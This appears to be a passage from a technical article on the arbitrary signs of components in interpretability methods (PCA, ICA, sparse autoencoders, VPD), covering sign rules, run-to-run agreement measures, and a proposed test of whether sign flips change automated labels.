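Near ties also make the rule unstable. A new sample of texts might turn v from (0.70, −0.71) to (0.71, −0.70), a change of less than one degree. The rule reverses the first vector and keeps the second, so it returns (−0.70, 0.71) for one sample and (0.71, −0.70) for the other, which point in almost opposite directions.

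### Rules based on the data

Bro and colleagues call the largest-entry rule ad hoc because it is unrelated to what the data look like. Their own rule, the third in the table, is meant to point a component the same way as most of the data. (The full version computes a similar sum over the coordinates, and follows the larger sum if the two disagree.) One of their examples lists alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries. Every number in the data is positive, yet MATLAB returned a first component with only negative entries. Their rule reverses its sign. They also resampled a set of 61 light spectra 100 times, and found that the components flipped between samples with MATLAB's signs but not with the new rule.

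PCA on a network's activations is a harder case because it first subtracts the mean, which leaves data on both sides of zero. Bro and colleagues acknowledge that the sign can then become close to arbitrary. The decision can be narrow, as in the example, where the positive squares add up to 68 and the negative squares to 72. Because the rule squares each value, the two texts at −6 outweigh the five with positive activations, so "most of the data" doesn't mean most of the texts.

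The skewness rule puts the longer tail on the positive side, so that a list of the highest activations shows the rare, strong cases. *Decomposing data sets into skewness modes* (2009) uses the same average of cubes to choose the directions themselves. Cubing gives extreme values even more weight than squaring does, so one text can decide the sign. If a new sample has another 1 in place of the 8, the activations after subtracting the new mean are 2 for five texts and −5 for two. The average cube falls from 12 to −30, and the rule reverses the component. If we draw seven texts at random from the original seven, with replacement, we miss the text at 8 about a third of the time.

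### Labelled examples

Researchers in representation engineering, who look for directions that correspond to concepts such as honesty, use labels to choose a direction's sign. They run a model on pairs of prompts, subtract one activation vector in each pair from the other, and take the first principal component of the differences. They then choose the sign that puts the labelled examples on the correct sides. Some shuffle the order within each pair before subtracting, so the differences point both ways about equally often. A rule that follows most of the data would then have little basis for choosing a sign, but the labels still determine it.

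This is the only rule in the table that connects the sign to a meaning, which the researcher has to supply. Someone studying deception would count lying texts as the positive examples and get the opposite sign from the same labels. The researcher also has to know which concept to test for, which is seldom possible with thousands of unlabelled components.

### What a sign rule can and cannot provide

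Any rule for choosing the sign of a vector with two or more entries must have points where the chosen sign flips suddenly. This follows from a general theorem about choosing one representative among equivalent descriptions, which Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*.

The two-dimensional case shows why. Suppose we turn v slowly through half a circle until it reaches −v. The rule must return the same vector for both, because they describe the same component. If it keeps the vector at the start, it must reverse it at the end. Somewhere in between, it switches from keeping to reversing, and at that point a tiny turn reverses the result. A well-chosen rule can put this jump where few components fall, but it can't remove the jump.

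Away from the jumps, a rule gives two people who analyse the same data the same sign, so they can compare labels and activations directly. The rule also helps with anything calculated from the components. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) describes how, in regressions on principal components, a coefficient changes sign whenever its component does. Nobody can interpret how the coefficients develop over time unless the components keep their signs.

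But a rule gives no evidence that the positive end is the meaningful one. Four of the five rules use only the numbers in v or a, and the fifth uses a concept chosen beforehand. Rules that favour extreme activations can make the less readable end positive. The "again" neuron, for instance, has its clearest examples among its weak activations.

### Reporting that needs no sign rule

Researchers can often avoid choosing a sign by reporting quantities that don't depend on it, such as the contribution. Reversing a subcomponent's sign changes an activation of −3 to 3, but the subcomponent still adds 6 units towards "her" on the same sentence. Contributions describe single inputs, however, so Bushnaq and colleagues needed a sign rule, based on average activations, to summarise how two subcomponents interact across a dataset.

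Separate labels for each end of a component also stay correct after a sign reversal if they don't use the words "positive" and "negative". If a label has to mention signs, it can include a reference point, such as "positive on 'the'", so that a later user can run the model on "the" and check whether the software has reversed the component.

For comparing two components, many researchers use the absolute value of the cosine between their directions. This works for PCA and ICA, where one vector and its sign describe the component. A subcomponent in parameter decomposition has two vectors, and taking both absolute values separately can hide a real difference. The cosine between the two rank-one matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, is safer:

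cos(UVᵀ, U′V′ᵀ) = cos(U, U′) × cos(V, V′).

Suppose the cosine is −0.9 for the write directions and −0.8 for the read directions. The product is 0.72, so the subcomponents do much the same thing under opposite sign conventions. If the read cosine is 0.8 instead, the product is −0.72, and the subcomponents respond to similar inputs but push the output in opposite directions. The absolute values of the cosines are the same in both cases.

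### The Amari distance

For ICA, researchers can compare whole decompositions with the Amari distance. Let the columns of A be the write directions from one run and the columns of B those from another. The matrix P = A⁻¹B then shows how to build each direction in B from the directions in A. With pᵢⱼ for the entries of P, the distance is

Σᵢ (Σⱼ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pᵢₖ| − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pₖⱼ| − 1).

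The first part divides the entries of each row by the largest entry in that row, adds up the results and subtracts 1. The second part does the same for each column. A row or column with a single non-zero entry contributes 0.

If the first direction in B is −3 times the second in A, and the second in B is twice the first in A, then every row and column of P has exactly one non-zero entry. The distance is therefore 0, although the order, the lengths and one sign differ. If B is instead A rotated by 45 degrees, all four entries of P have the same absolute value and the distance is 4, the maximum for two components. A rotation of 10 degrees gives a distance of 0.71.

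The distance is zero exactly when the two runs differ only in order, scale and sign. Otherwise, the value also depends on column lengths, so both runs should use the same convention for scale, such as giving every component a variance of one. The formula also requires invertible matrices, which excludes most sparse autoencoders because they have more latents than the space has dimensions.

### Matching latents with signed cosines

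Researchers compare two sparse autoencoders by matching each latent in one to its closest counterpart in the other, usually by the cosine between decoder vectors. For ReLU latents, this comparison should use the signed cosine rather than its absolute value. Suppose one autoencoder has a latent with decoder vector d that is active on male names, and the other has a latent with decoder vector −d that is active on female names. Their absolute cosine is 1, a perfect match, but they respond to different texts and need different labels.

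Theory supports treating the sign as part of the result. In *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that, in an idealised case, an autoencoder with ReLU or TopK and one latent per concept has a single best solution, apart from the order of the latents. They assume that concepts are non-negative and so rare that two almost never occur together. In a small counterexample without the one-sided activation function, solutions with plus and minus signs are equally good.

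In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random starting weights). They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some decoder vector there had a signed cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but many latents reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did.

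Agreement can be much lower. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30 percent of features were shared between seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. The figures from the two studies don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match.

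### Does penalizing large weights help?

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to raise agreement between training runs by penalizing the squared weights. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same latent in another run. On images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from 1.7 to 22.5 percent. In TopK autoencoders for the language model Pythia-70M, the fraction rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, and the average best cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. Random directions would give an average best cosine of about 0.18 with this many latents and dimensions, so the unpenalized runs had little in common.

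The penalty also eliminated most of the dictionary. With 40 latents active at a time, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived in the penalized Pythia autoencoder. About 600 of these (35 percent) were shared, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of shared latents rose far less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they have not tested this.

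The improvement doesn't come from removing a symmetry either. Cosines don't depend on length, the matching doesn't depend on order, and the decoder vectors already had unit length. Jedryszek and Crook also used absolute cosines, which would count opposite latents as matches, so their shared fractions may be slightly too high, both with and without the penalty.

### Agreement between runs of VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues compared two VPD runs with different seeds. For each vector or matrix in one run, they found the most similar one in the other by cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. The right-hand column gives the same score before training.

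| What they compared | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write directions U | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions V | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Rank-one matrices UVᵀ | 0.28 | 0.01 |

They don't mention taking absolute values. If they used signed cosines, arbitrary signs could lower the scores for U and V. For example, if both runs found exactly the same subcomponents but half had opposite signs, half the vectors would have a best cosine of 1 and the rest perhaps 0.13. The average would be about 0.57, not far above the reported scores.

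The third row rules out this explanation. Reversing a subcomponent doesn't change its matrix, so identical subcomponents would score 1 in that row, but the score is 0.28. Most of the disagreement is therefore real. The matrix score is lower than the other two partly because it multiplies the cosines for U and V, and two cosines of 0.5 give 0.25. It is still more than 20 times its level before training.

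Transcoders trained on the model's final predictions, as VPD is, agreed about as well or slightly less, with scores of 0.35 and 0.44. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, reached 0.61 and 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case two good runs need not agree.

The sign question also affects their test for feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one concept among several components. They measured the share of components in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one, counting two components as a match if their write directions had a cosine above 0.5. The share was 57 percent for one pair of transcoders and 2.7 percent for a pair of VPD decompositions. If the cosines were signed and VPD's signs were random, both matches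 of a subcomponent with two true matches would pass the threshold only a quarter of the time. Correcting for this could raise 2.7 percent to about 11 percent at most, so VPD would still have much less splitting by this measure.

### Different latents, same subspace

Some disagreement between runs falls between a symmetry and a real difference. Suppose one run has four latents at right angles to each other, and another has four that each combine the first four with weights of 0.5 or −0.5. Every cosine between the runs is then 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair of latents reaches the 0.7 threshold, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

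Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this among the latents that rarely reappeared. Together, these latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they spanned a similar space from run to run. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder vectors in one run worked almost as well on another. The researchers conclude that different seeds often pick different axes within a shared region. This is not a strict symmetry, because choosing other axes changes which latents are active and usually changes the reconstruction a little. But as with a strict symmetry, a description of the whole group may hold in every run while the labels of its individual latents hold in only one.

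Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 percent. GPT-5 predicted from the label alone whether a latent was stable with an accuracy of 0.88. Labels about word fragments or punctuation therefore deserve extra suspicion, at least in autoencoders like these.

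### A proposed sign-flip test

None of these comparisons measures whether flipping a component's sign changes the explainer's label. The procedure proposed below would test this directly by relabeling a component after flipping its sign and checking whether the label changes more than it does when the component is relabeled without a flip.

1. Draw a random sample of components, for example 200 subcomponents from a VPD decomposition.
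2. Make a reversed copy of each by changing the sign of both its read and write directions. If the component has a bias, reverse that too, and if it has separate thresholds for the two signs, swap them. Check that every contribution is the same as before.
3. Recalculate everything the explainer will see, including the printed activations and any list of tokens that the write direction favours. Keep the passages the same.
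4. Label the original twice, in separate runs, and the reversed copy once, with the same prompt and settings.
5. In the label of the reversed copy, swap "positive" and "negative" wherever they refer to the sign of the activation. A correct label for the copy would have them the other way round.
6. Ask a judge who doesn't know which labels came from the copy whether the two labels in each pair describe the same behaviour. Compare the original's first label with its second, and then with the label of the copy.

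The original needs a second label because language models rarely write the same label twice. Suppose the two labels of the original disagree for 30 of the 200 components, and the labels of the original and the copy disagree for 52. The flip then accounts for 22 extra disagreements, or 11 percentage points. If the labels disagree only after the flip for 34 components and only between the unflipped runs for 12, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

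Keeping the passages fixed isolates the effect of the printed signs. A second version of the test could also repeat the selection of passages. A method that picks the highest activations would then select passages from the other end of the component for the reversed copy, and the label should change if the two ends have different meanings. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the problem comes from selecting examples and how much from reading them.

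As a control, a researcher can leave a ReLU autoencoder unchanged but print a latent's activations with a minus sign and reverse the write direction used for the token lists. The latent's contributions stay the same, and its nonzero activations still all share one sign. Any new mention of suppression in the explanations, beyond the usual variation, would then come from the minus signs.

Researchers could measure whether warnings work by running the same test with and without the warning in Bushnaq and colleagues' prompt and counting how many labels the warning changes. A low rate of change would mean the labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong. For example, an explainer who writes "suppresses X" for both copies passes the test, so such a label still needs an ablation experiment.
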